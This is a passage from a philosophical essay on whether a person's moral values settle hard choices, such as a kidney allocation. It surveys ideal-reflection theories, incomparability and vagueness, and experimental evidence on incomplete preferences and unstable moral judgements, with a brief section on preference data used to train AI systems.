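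These replies probably save the idea of an ideal adviser, but they make the advice somewhat less determinate, because someone has to decide how much information is enough and different limits could lead to different advice. The objection is much stronger for choices between whole lives, such as whether to become a parent, than for the decision about the kidney. Weighing the two patients' claims is hard, but it doesn't require the committee member to become either of them.

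Rosati also objected that a person may not care what her adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered a related worry of Rosati's by arguing that a person's ideals about who to be are already part of what motivates her. If so, an adviser who started from those ideals need not be so alien to her. This reply helps most when her ideals are clear.

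### Values to discover and values to create

Carlsmith also objects that the view makes people too passive. Someone with full information who tries to do "whatever I would do with full information" gets no guidance, because she is already in that position and still has to decide. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He treats hypothetical selves as advisers whom a person may consult but is free to ignore.

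This doesn't by itself show that values are unsettled. That depends on whether the committee member would choose the same way every time she reached that point. If she would always choose B, a subjectivist could say that her values favoured B all along, even though she experienced the choice as an act of creation.

Gloor's account centres on whether ideal reflection would lead a person to a single set of values. He calls her values under-defined if her beliefs and psychology don't determine a unique set. On one picture he describes, her idealised values are there for her to discover, because open-minded reflection would lead her to a single conclusion. On the other, reflection may never finish unless she commits herself to some principles, so she has to create part of the answer. The test is whether she would reach the same conclusion if she reflected many times, with small differences in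 how she went about it.

Suppose the committee member could reflect on the kidney decision a thousand times. If she confidently chose B in every run, her values would favour B. Her values would be under-defined if she confidently chose A in half the runs and B in the other half, or if every run left her as unsure as she is today. Gloor treats this as a matter of degree, so her values would be much better defined if she chose B in 950 runs than if she chose B in 550.

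The test helps define what it would mean to have a settled value, but nobody can carry it out, and agreement between runs isn't always enough. Gloor himself imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it would give up all their other values to get more. If every run included the sweet, they could all end in the same morality of eating sweets. Most people would want to throw out those runs, but they would then need a standard for which runs count, which means choosing the ideal conditions again.

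Gloor thinks the truth lies between discovery and creation, with more creation than people usually suppose. He also sees nothing wrong with committing oneself before reflection is complete. Athletic fitness can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's, and someone can train for marathons knowing that sprinting would have been an equally good interpretation. The committee member could likewise decide to be someone who honours long waits. The decision would then shape her later answers, as a shopper's first price for a bottle of wine does, but she would know that she had made it.

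### Whether any theory could cover every case

Richard Ngo doubts that even unlimited reflection would produce a complete and satisfying moral theory. He uses the term "moral indefinability" for the claim that no theory can give acceptable answers to every dilemma while being simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules.

Part of his argument is that judgements about small cases often conflict with judgements about very large ones. Most people think killing a child is terrible and not having children is fine. But many also think human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened only because nobody had children. A theory could fit all these judgements by using one set of principles below some number of lives and another above it, but any number would look arbitrary.

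He also argues that moral concepts have no exact boundaries. Nobody can say exactly what counts as being alive, given viruses, fires and embryos, and there may be no exact point at which someone becomes contented or bored. A moral principle that depends on contentment will therefore be unclear in some cases.

Ngo responds to the appeal to ideal reflection by arguing that there is no standard idealised version of a person, and that an idealised self might agree with him. Every run of the committee member's reflection could then end in the same conclusion, that nothing settles the choice between A and B, and her values would still be unsettled on the case.

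Ngo accepts that secular ethics is young and still has much progress to make. The conflicts he describes may therefore show only that nobody has found the right theory yet. Most of them also involve unusual cases, such as extinction, and theories could fail in those cases while giving clear answers about much of ordinary life.

### How much agreement is enough

Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that different kinds of reflection might mostly lead to the same conclusions. It is hard to believe that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If none of the plausible ones would, then devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake for him, however much they disagreed about other things. Vague words are similar, in that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to be bald.

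A commenter on Gwern's summary applies this to Sobel's problem. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, it seems reasonable to conclude that neither is better for her than the other. Both could still be better than a third life that all her informed selves reject. The committee member might likewise favor A in some runs of reflection and B in others, but conclude in all of them that nobody should get a kidney because of their race.

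This is a good reply to anyone who thinks some disagreement makes ideal reflection useless. But it means giving up the claim that every hard question has an answer in a person's values, and we can mostly only guess how much agreement there would be. Carlsmith guesses that a person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where she started.

Smith hoped for much more, namely agreement between different people. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he compared caring about justice with loving a city. Someone who cares about justice thinks that a person who cares only for himself has gone wrong, whereas someone from Leningrad doesn't think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin. Smith took this to show that people think of moral claims as being about a fact that is the same for everyone. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that there are reasons for action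 only if fully rational people would converge in what they want, and that there are grounds for some confidence that they would.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argued that Smith had justified neither claim. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that the book was wrong about what makes a person's basic desires open to reasoned criticism, and looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. Whether the committee member has settled values doesn't depend on Smith being right. If all her runs of reflection favoured B and all of a colleague's favoured A, both would have settled values.

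### Starting from the standpoint a person already has

The philosopher Sharon Street avoids much of the trouble with ideal advisers by starting from what a person values now. According to her constructivism, anyone who values anything has a practical standpoint, and claims about that person's reasons are true when they follow from that standpoint. What follows depends on what it is to value something. For example, someone who claims to be fully committed to saving a patient, but sees no reason at all to take the only step that would save the patient, doesn't have that commitment.

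On this account, the committee member can have settled values that she hasn't noticed. If she believes that luck should never affect who gets treatment, and that a long wait is purely luck, she is already committed, without any superhuman reasoning, to the view that A's seven years of waiting give him no extra claim. But if she cares about waiting, dependants and years of life, and nothing else she values implies how to trade them off, her standpoint may not settle the choice. Street's account therefore seems to fit people who have settled values on some questions but not others.

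This view also implies that a perfectly consistent person who valued torturing others above everything else would have reason to torture them. Many people dislike this consequence, but Street accepts it. She thinks such a person would be very unlike any real human being, though not that he would be mistaken about his reasons.

### The realist's answer

Moral realists can say he is mistaken, because they think moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude. They also have an easy answer to Enoch's question about the watch. People should be informed, calm and unbiased when they think about the kidney because this makes them more likely to find the right answer. If the committee member's runs of reflection lead to different conclusions, some of those conclusions are wrong.

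Realists then have to explain why reflection should lead people towards the truth, given that evolution and upbringing have shaped the judgements they start from. Street has made this objection in detail. Even if realists can answer it, the right answer about the kidney need not follow from the committee member's own values.

Moral realism doesn't guarantee a right answer in every case. Gloor argues in *I'm an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined* that experts would agree on some basic moral principles but diverge beyond them, even with help from a superintelligent adviser. A commenter replied that a realist could accept gaps in morality, since ideal judges might all agree that there is no fact about how to rank certain options. Gloor instead expects some experts to stay undecided and others to commit to different views.

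Some people who doubt realism still want to reflect for as long as possible in case realism is true. Gloor thinks this makes sense for someone with no firm convictions, who has little to lose, but much less sense for someone who would risk losing a view she already cares about. The committee member has no firm view about A and B, so on Gloor's view she should probably keep thinking, although the patients can't wait indefinitely.

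## The view that values are settled on some comparisons and open on others

The committee member has no settled view about patients A and B, but she is certain that nobody should get a kidney because of their race. Suppose we change only how long B has waited. She picks B without hesitation if B has waited seven years, as A has, because B has dependants and would gain more years of life. She may be just as sure that A should have the kidney if B joined the list last week. For some waiting times in between, her values may favour neither patient.

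On this view, a person's values form a partial ordering, meaning that her rankings are coherent but incomplete. The gaps are pairs of options that she neither ranks nor regards as equally good. The moderate version of the construction view describes how people come up with an answer when they reach a gap. Partial determinacy is the claim that, before they reflected, some answers were already right or wrong by their own values and others were neither.

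### The small-improvement test

In 1986 Joseph Raz used a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist to distinguish a gap in someone's values from a tie. Suppose a graduate finds neither career better, and the law firm then offers her £1,000 more a year. She would prefer the better-paid law job to the original one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would also make law better than the clarinet. But most people in her position would be no closer to a decision, which suggests that the careers had not been equal.

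Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies this small-improvement test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the war between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of being useful in the fighting would not have settled the choice for him.

The improvement has to be something the person notices and cares about, since an extra pound a year might leave the graduate unmoved only because it is so small. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the more serious problem that the test can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options to which "better than" and "equally good" are too vague to apply. So the test may rule out a clear tie without explaining why neither option ranks above the other.

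### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz thought that the two careers were incomparable. It is false that either is better and false that they are equally good, so the graduate may reasonably choose either. (Philosophers also use "incommensurable" for quite different cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Trumping leaves no gap. If waiting trumped everything else, the committee member would simply pick A.)

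In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) thinks such options can be compared, but not as better, worse or equal. One of her arguments compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart can be compared with a very bad painter, because he was clearly the greater artist. Suppose the painter then improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn two artists who can be compared into two who can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is better and they fail the test for equality, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

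Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time must eventually leave a heap of one grain. That conclusion is false even though no step looks wrong, and the conclusion about Mozart could be false in the same way.

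In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome argues that the open comparisons are vague. He starts with colours. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely not. Between them are colours that are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not redder. Similarly, for Sartre's student, staying with his mother may be neither definitely better than leaving nor definitely not better.

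Broome relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. A vague word can be made precise in many ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. A man with no hair is definitely bald because he is bald wherever we draw the line. If a man is a borderline case, "he is bald" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But "he is either bald or not bald" is true on every sharpening. An "or" statement can therefore be definitely true even when neither of its parts is.

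Broome uses this to explain what goes wrong in a variation on the student's story. On Monday the student could travel to Britain fairly safely, but he chooses to stay with his mother. On Tuesday the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. He ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, he never turned down a better option, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. If the gap is vagueness, then on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. He therefore definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about whether he made it on Monday or Tuesday.

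Broome once argued more generally that if it is definitely false that A has the stronger claim to the kidney, but not definitely false that B has, then B's claim is definitely stronger, because B seems to be ahead. If this principle always held, every gap would be a case of vagueness. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers holidays in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore definitely false that Ireland is the better destination, and not definitely false that France is. But France isn't definitely better, because on some ways of making "large" precise, neither country is large. Broome thinks the example is contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

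Chang replies that settling a hard choice is unlike settling a borderline case. If we stipulate that a man with a certain number of hairs counts as bald, there is nothing left to argue about. But if the student stipulated a precise meaning for "better", he would still wonder whether to go. This is a good objection if only the word is vague, but it is weaker if it is unsettled how much the student cares about his mother compared with his country, since a new definition wouldn't settle that.

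The three readings also differ on what is settled. If the committee member's values make the two kidney patients incomparable or on a par, then her values definitely do not favour A. Only if the comparison is vague is it unsettled whether they favour A. But on all three readings, she has no hidden ranking of the two patients.

### Admissible completions and the unanimity rule

Economists have worked with gaps like these for decades. In 1970 Amartya Sen considered whether total well-being in Rome fell when the city burned while Nero enjoyed playing his fiddle. The total falls on any reasonable comparison of Nero's pleasure with other Romans' suffering, so we can say that it fell without knowing exactly how to compare them. The philosopher Isaac Levi applied a similar idea to conflicts within one person. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argued that someone torn between values should keep open every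 ranking she hasn't ruled out, rather than act as if she had settled on one.

To state the idea exactly, let C be the set of a person's admissible completions. Each completion is a full ranking of the options that keeps every comparison she has settled and fills in the others in a way that is consistent with her values. The unanimity rule is then:

x is determinately better than y if and only if x ranks above y in every completion in C.

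If some completions rank x above y and others rank y above x, neither is determinately better. If every completion ranks them equal, they are determinately equal, so the rule distinguishes a tie from a gap in her values. The rule applies supervaluationism to one person's values, treating each completion as one way to make "better by her lights" precise.

Suppose the committee member scores each patient out of 100 for time waited and for the benefit to the patient and any dependants. Patient A gets 90 and 40, and patient B gets 50 and 85. Waiting has a weight of w and benefit has a weight of 1 − w, so A's total is 90w + 40(1 − w). Her values imply that w is between 0.3 and 0.7 but don't narrow it further. The table adds A+, who is just like A but has waited slightly longer, and D, who has waited longer still but would gain almost nothing from a transplant.

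| Patient | Waiting | Benefit | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 85 | 74.5 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| A+ | 92 | 40 | 55.6 | 66 | 76.4 |
| D | 95 | 5 | 32 | 50 | 68 |

B is better than A when w is below about 0.53, and A is better when w is above that, so neither is determinately better. A+ is better than A at every weight but still worse than B at 0.3, so A and B pass the small-improvement test for a gap.

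Under this rule, one option can be determinately better than another despite being worse in some respect. A is determinately better than D because A has the higher total at every admissible weight, even though D has waited longer.

The middle weight, 0.5, is no more faithful to her values than any other weight in the range, so the fact that it favours B by 67.5 to 65 doesn't settle the comparison. How she should choose when the rule doesn't rank the options is a separate question, and it is especially pressing if an option risks catastrophe.

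The range's exact ends are a more awkward problem. If nothing about her fixes the weight at 0.53, it is hard to believe that something fixes the limit at 0.7 rather than 0.71. The limits are presumably vague too, but this affects only some comparisons. For example, A beats D at any weight below 0.875, so it beats D across the whole range whether the limit is 0.7 or 0.75.

The unanimity rule also has a mathematical basis. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory except completeness, then a set of utility functions represents those preferences. The person regards x as at least as good as y exactly when x has at least as much expected utility as y on every function in the set. The theorem describes incomplete preferences that are otherwise orderly, but it doesn't show whether anyone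 has them.

### Experiments that let people decline to choose

To find out whether people have a settled preference between two options, experimenters have let them postpone the choice, leave it to chance or say that they don't know. People can do any of these for reasons other than lacking a preference. In a 2006 experiment, for example, people put off choosing between a gamble and a sure amount even when waiting cost them a little. They may have had no preference, or they may have wanted to keep their options open.

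*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who could defer choosing with people who had to choose. For most of those who deferred, incomplete but transitive preferences explained their behaviour better than standard utility maximisation did. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill object that people in such studies might defer because they like flexibility or are still learning what they want.

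In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Over 21 choices, Urn A went from 100 red balls to 100 black ones in steps of five, while Urn B always held the same unknown mixture. Participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent and let a random device choose. Someone who valued Urn B at a definite level should have been indifferent at most once, since only one mixture in Urn A would match it. About half the participants chose the random device more than once. This hardly ever happened when a guaranteed payment replaced Urn B, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

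Some people might like to randomise, perhaps as a hedge. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) designed a further task to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Among participants whose choices had conflicted with the standard models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions.

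Halevy and colleagues asked 218 people to bet on which of two shapes was larger, or to randomize between the two bets. People chose to randomize in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 percent of these cases and hedging another 38 percent. Even very flexible models of complete preferences could not explain the remaining 30 percent.

These studies of urns and shapes are good evidence that people sometimes can't rank two options, but the difficulty was mostly about facts. The participants all wanted to win but didn't know which bet was more likely to pay. The committee member, by contrast, has all the facts on the form but doesn't know how to weigh them.

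An experiment by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, reported in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), is closer to her problem. They offered 639 people pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble might pay $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm used their rankings to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and ignored any "don't know" answers. People therefore had a reason to rank the gambles when they could and to decline when they couldn't.

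Thirty-nine percent of people said at least once that they didn't know, but did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They seemed to distinguish not knowing from a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. On average, the payouts of the two gambles also differed more when people said they didn't know than when they reported a tie.

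Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 percent still said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43 percent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact odds, 37 percent still said it at least once. These people apparently hadn't settled how much risk they would accept for a larger prize, which is a trade-off between things they cared about.

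The participants also faced the same comparisons without the option to decline. Fourteen percent of the preferences they stated when free to decline reversed when they were forced to choose, and 95 percent of participants had at least one reversal. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many people have gaps they are unaware of. They may be right, but random error would also produce more reversals on close questions, so the reversals are much weaker evidence than the "don't know" answers. Halevy and colleagues add that the payment scheme didn't guarantee honest answers and gave people no way to ask for a random choice.

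The 3 percent figure is probably a poor guide to moral questions, since small gambles are among the simplest choices an experimenter can offer. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the twenty interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and found at least one sign in 18 interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But feeling torn isn't the same as having a gap, so we can't use these interviews to estimate how common gaps are.

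### What forced choices hide from AI developers

Developers of AI systems often show people two answers from a model and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices and use it to adjust the first. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people usually have to pick one answer and can't say that they find the two incomparable. They prove that when someone who finds the answers incomparable is forced to pick, her choices will look irrational, because she may choose at random and then reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again.

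Wang makes a related point about someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference after further thought. A system trained only on choices can't distinguish these cases.

Forced choices can sometimes reveal gaps in people's preferences. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) show that, with suitable additional data, a population's combined choices can sometimes rule out that everyone has complete preferences. This would show that some people have gaps, but not where any one person's gaps are. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

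Developers could offer people an "incomparable" button. Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seem to have at least distinguished it from indifference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions a system had to ask to learn their priorities.

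Wang suggests building an AI system from several models that give slightly different weights to the same goals. If all the models favour one option, the system prefers it, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. This is the unanimity rule, with each model as an admissible completion. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it.

### Whether every gap is hidden knowledge

Epistemicists deny that vagueness leaves anything open. They think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, so losing one particular hair makes a man bald. Similarly, the committee member's values might give waiting an exact weight, say 0.55. Her values would then favour A, but she would be unable to tell.

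The small-improvement test doesn't refute epistemicism. Suppose someone is holding two large jars of coins that feel equally heavy. Adding a coin to one makes it heavier than it was, but she still can't tell which jar is heavier, even though there is a fact about it. The experiments don't refute epistemicism either, because people who can't discover their own preferences might also defer, randomise or say they don't know.

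Wang notes that epistemicism is a minority view and replies that Sartre's student would have found his choice hard even if he had known exactly what would happen to his mother and how much he would contribute to the war. This shows that ignorance of the consequences isn't the whole difficulty. But an epistemicist can say that the student also didn't know how much he cared about each.

Just as the weight of a jar depends on the coins in it, the weight the committee member gives to waiting would have to depend on something about her, such as her choices, her feelings, her principles or what she would conclude after reflection. If all of these fit 0.45 as well as 0.55, it is hard to see what else could make either one the right weight.

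Epistemicists can answer that all these facts together fix an exact weight in a way too complicated to trace. We can't rule this out, but it is unclear why she should care about such a weight. It would play no part in her thinking, and a trivial difference in her psychology could have reversed the resulting ranking. If epistemicists say instead that ideal reflection would reveal the weight, the gap disappears only if reflection would lead her to a single answer.

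Epistemicism is more plausible as a view about morality, since a moral realist can hold that there is an exact truth about how much a long wait should count, even if nobody will ever know it. But that truth wouldn't settle the committee member's own values.

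## Whether moral judgements survive repetition and rewording

If the committee member's values settle some comparisons and leave others open, her answers should be steady on the settled ones and may vary on the open ones. Researchers can check this by asking people the same moral question several times, and by changing its order or wording in ways that should make no moral difference.

### The same dilemma a week later

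*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) describes a study Rehren ran with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. They gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save several others. One was the footbridge case. In another, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a switch would send it into a room with one. In a third, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people.

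People rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again. The researchers had changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious.

Among the 288 people who completed both rounds and passed the attention checks, the average correlation between the two ratings of a dilemma was 0.66. Forty-nine percent of ratings changed between rounds, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's view of whether the agent should act. Most of these reversals were larger than a move from 3 to 5, and they averaged 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale.

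Among the people who completed a third round, 20 percent had reversed their judgement about the gas between the first two rounds, 11 percent about the footbridge and 6 percent about the surgeon.

People differed less than one might expect in how likely they were to reverse a judgement. Forty-six percent reversed on none of the six dilemmas, close to the roughly 40 percent expected if everyone had a 14 percent chance of reversing on each (0.86⁶ = 0.40). So the reversals came from many people changing on one or two dilemmas, not from a few who changed on everything.

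Some psychologists use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the best overall outcome. If they repeated the test a week later, about one person in seven would get a different label.

Helzer and colleagues had been more optimistic in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), describing people's judgements as highly consistent. They asked 122 adults about five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart and found a correlation of 0.66. The two studies measured different things, although their results seem to agree exactly. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, which is usually steadier than the individual answers, whereas the other study's figure is for single dilemmas.

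### Whether people had changed their minds for a reason

A philosopher need not worry when people change their answers because they heard a good argument. To see how often this had happened, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round, again about a week later, and 241 people completed it properly.

If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes should mostly have lasted. Suppose a woman's rating of the gas case goes from 3 to 5. If the change is lasting, the best guess for her rating in the third week is 5. If her real position never moved and both ratings were random departures from it, the best guess is 4. So each point of movement should be followed by no further movement if the change was lasting, and by half a point back if it was entirely random. Rehren's estimate was 0.39 of a point back, which is much closer to what random variation would produce but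 leaves some room for lasting change.

People's own reports also suggest that most reversals did not come from reflection. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, but only 16 percent said they had changed their mind about any of them as a result. These people accounted for fewer than one in five of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking, who should have been readier to revise their views, were no more likely to reverse.

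Rehren says these tests could have supported the idea that people change their answers for reasons, but can't rule it out. Someone might be persuaded one week and persuaded back the next, and people are poor judges of why they changed an answer. Still, it would be odd if good arguments so often lost their effect within a week. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes people regard as moral tend to hold up when someone challenges them directly, and nobody challenged the participants in Rehren's study.

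People also reverse their views on general moral statements, so the instability may not arise only because philosophers designed sacrificial dilemmas to be hard. Rehren compared the dilemmas with a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree with such statements, for example that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Among 127 people who answered it three times, 13 to 20 percent reversed their view of a typical statement over two and a half years, and 10 to 15 percent did so over one year. Those rates are close to the rate for dilemmas over a single week.

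It is striking that answers were only a little less consistent after two and a half years than after the shorter interval, much as Converse had found with policy opinions. But this comparison doesn't show that the dilemmas are as easy as the statements, since the intervals were so different and nobody seems to have screened the questionnaire data for careless answers.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

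Asking a question two or three times can show that a person's answers change, but not how often they would give each answer. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session.

In the larger of the two experiments, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. They saw each of the six pairs of patients twice in a session, so those who finished all ten sessions saw each pair 20 times. The software swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the facts about them, so stable answers could not have come only from the layout of the form.

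Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person picked the patient she favored more often in a pair. If she picked A 16 times out of 20, her stability was 80 percent. Average stability was at least 99 percent on three pairs where one patient had a clearly better claim, and between 86 and 88 percent on three controversial pairs, including the one behind the committee member's choice. In their smaller experiment, with 19 people and different facts about the patients, average stability was about 90 percent on the only pair that really divided participants.

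Carelessness explains little of the difference. After each choice, people were asked to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (about 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10), which they probably would not have done if they had just pressed the wrong button.

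The closer the choice was, the more often people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured closeness by using each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave to waiting time, years of life and other factors, then scoring the two patients with those weights and comparing the scores.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with many more people. They analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session showed six repeated pairs twice. The patients now differed on up to eight facts. In the easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the trade-off was harder.

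Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. If people were only varying at random around fixed priorities, models from sessions a week apart should have agreed as well as models from neighbouring sessions. Instead, agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). So some people's priorities seem to have drifted, though not by much on average.

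In the steadiest group, people's judgements drifted because they relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. In the least steady group, the estimated importance of each fact kept changing from session to session, and people continued to use many facts at once. For AI models trained to predict an individual's choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one.

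Boerstler and colleagues report a more surprising result from a similar analysis. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. The small gap makes people look less consistent than they are, because each same-person model drew on only one session, whereas the models of different people drew on every session and so contained less noise. Even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule without lapses scored only 89 percent on the same-person test.

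### Comparing people with a coin

Whether 86 percent is high depends on what pure chance would produce. Chance alone would produce more than 50 percent, because the measure counts whichever answer a person gave more often. Ten tosses of a fair coin split five-five only about a quarter of the time. More often one side comes up six or seven times, and the measure would count that side as the usual answer.

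For an even number of tosses n, the expected stability of a fair coin is

½ × (1 + the probability of an exact tie).

With ten coin tosses, the probability of a tie is 252/1,024, or 0.246, so the expected stability is about 62 percent. With twenty tosses it is about 59 percent. Keswani and colleagues showed most people each pair between six and ten times, so random answers would have an expected stability of between 62 and 66 percent. The averages for controversial kidney pairs are all far above this range, so most answers to those pairs were far from random.

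An average can still combine people who responded differently. The table shows the spread of participants on the three controversial pairs in the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, and how often the results of 20 coin tosses would fall in each range.

| Stability | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 people | 15 people | 23 people | almost never |
| 80% to 99% | 20 people | 25 people | 21 people | 1% of the time |
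| 70% to 79% | 6 people | 7 people | 3 people | 10% of the time |
| 50% to 69% | 9 people | 8 people | 8 people | 88% of the time |

Asking political questions twice could not show whether everyone had a moderate leaning or whether some people had fixed opinions and the rest were guessing, but asking 20 times can. If everyone had given their favoured answer 87 percent of the time, only about 6 percent of those who saw a pair 20 times would have given the same answer every time. Between a quarter and two-fifths of people did, so participants differed in how consistently they answered.

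Converse's division into fixed opinions and coin tosses fits the data badly too. On each pair, 20 or more people had a stability between 80 and 99 percent, so they sometimes switched, but much less often than if they had been tossing a coin. Only eight or nine people on each pair look as though they might have been guessing, and a few of those may have had a slight preference.

The figures for kidneys and for sacrificial dilemmas are not directly comparable. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). By that measure, answers to the hard kidney choices may have been less steady than answers to the dilemmas, where 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint in a week. But the dilemmas offered a neutral answer, so undecided people didn't have to pick a side.

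### A weak leaning or an open question

Someone who picks patient B 86 percent of the time may have a settled value in favour of B and be making a mistake the other 14 percent of the time. But someone whose values leave the question open could make the same choices.

In the discussion of partial orderings, A scored 90 for waiting and 40 for benefit, and B scored 50 and 85. If B had since waited longer and now scored 65 for waiting, B would have the higher total when the weight on waiting was below about 0.64, and A would when it was above that.

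One committee member has a fixed weight of 0.5. Her values favour B by 75 to 65, but random error leads her to choose A 14 percent of the time. Her colleague has no exact weight, only a range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each time she chooses, she uses a weight from that range that depends on what comes to mind, with every weight equally likely. She picks B whenever the weight is below 0.64, which happens 86 percent of the time.

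The two women's records would look the same after any number of sessions, even though the first made a mistake by her own values whenever she picked A and the second never made one. Under the unanimity rule, neither patient is determinately better for the second woman, because some of the weights she might reasonably use favour A and others favour B.

The link between instability and difficulty doesn't distinguish the two women either. Keswani and colleagues take it as evidence that changes in people's answers are not just random noise, and it does show that the changes are related to what people care about. But random error also affects close choices more, just as a faulty scale is more likely to misorder two suitcases of nearly equal weight. Both women would answer an easy pair the same way every time, one because the gap in the scores is larger than her errors, the other because every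 weight in her range gives the same answer.

A second reversal also doesn't show that someone had no settled view. In Rehren's analysis, people who reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had more than seven times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. Suppose someone picks B over A with probability p each time, independently of their earlier answers. They reverse between the first two rounds with probability 2p(1 − p). They reverse both times if they answer B, A, B, with probability p²(1 − p), or A, B, A, with probability p(1 − p)². These add up to p(1 − p), so once they have reversed, they have a one-half chance of reversing again, whether they favour one answer strongly or not at all.

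So a person who has just reversed has a one in two chance of reversing again, whether p is 0.5 or 0.9. A stronger leaning makes a first reversal less likely, which is why people near the midpoint reverse most, but it doesn't change the chance of a second. Repeated reversals are good evidence against a lasting change of mind but no evidence about whether the person had a settled leaning.

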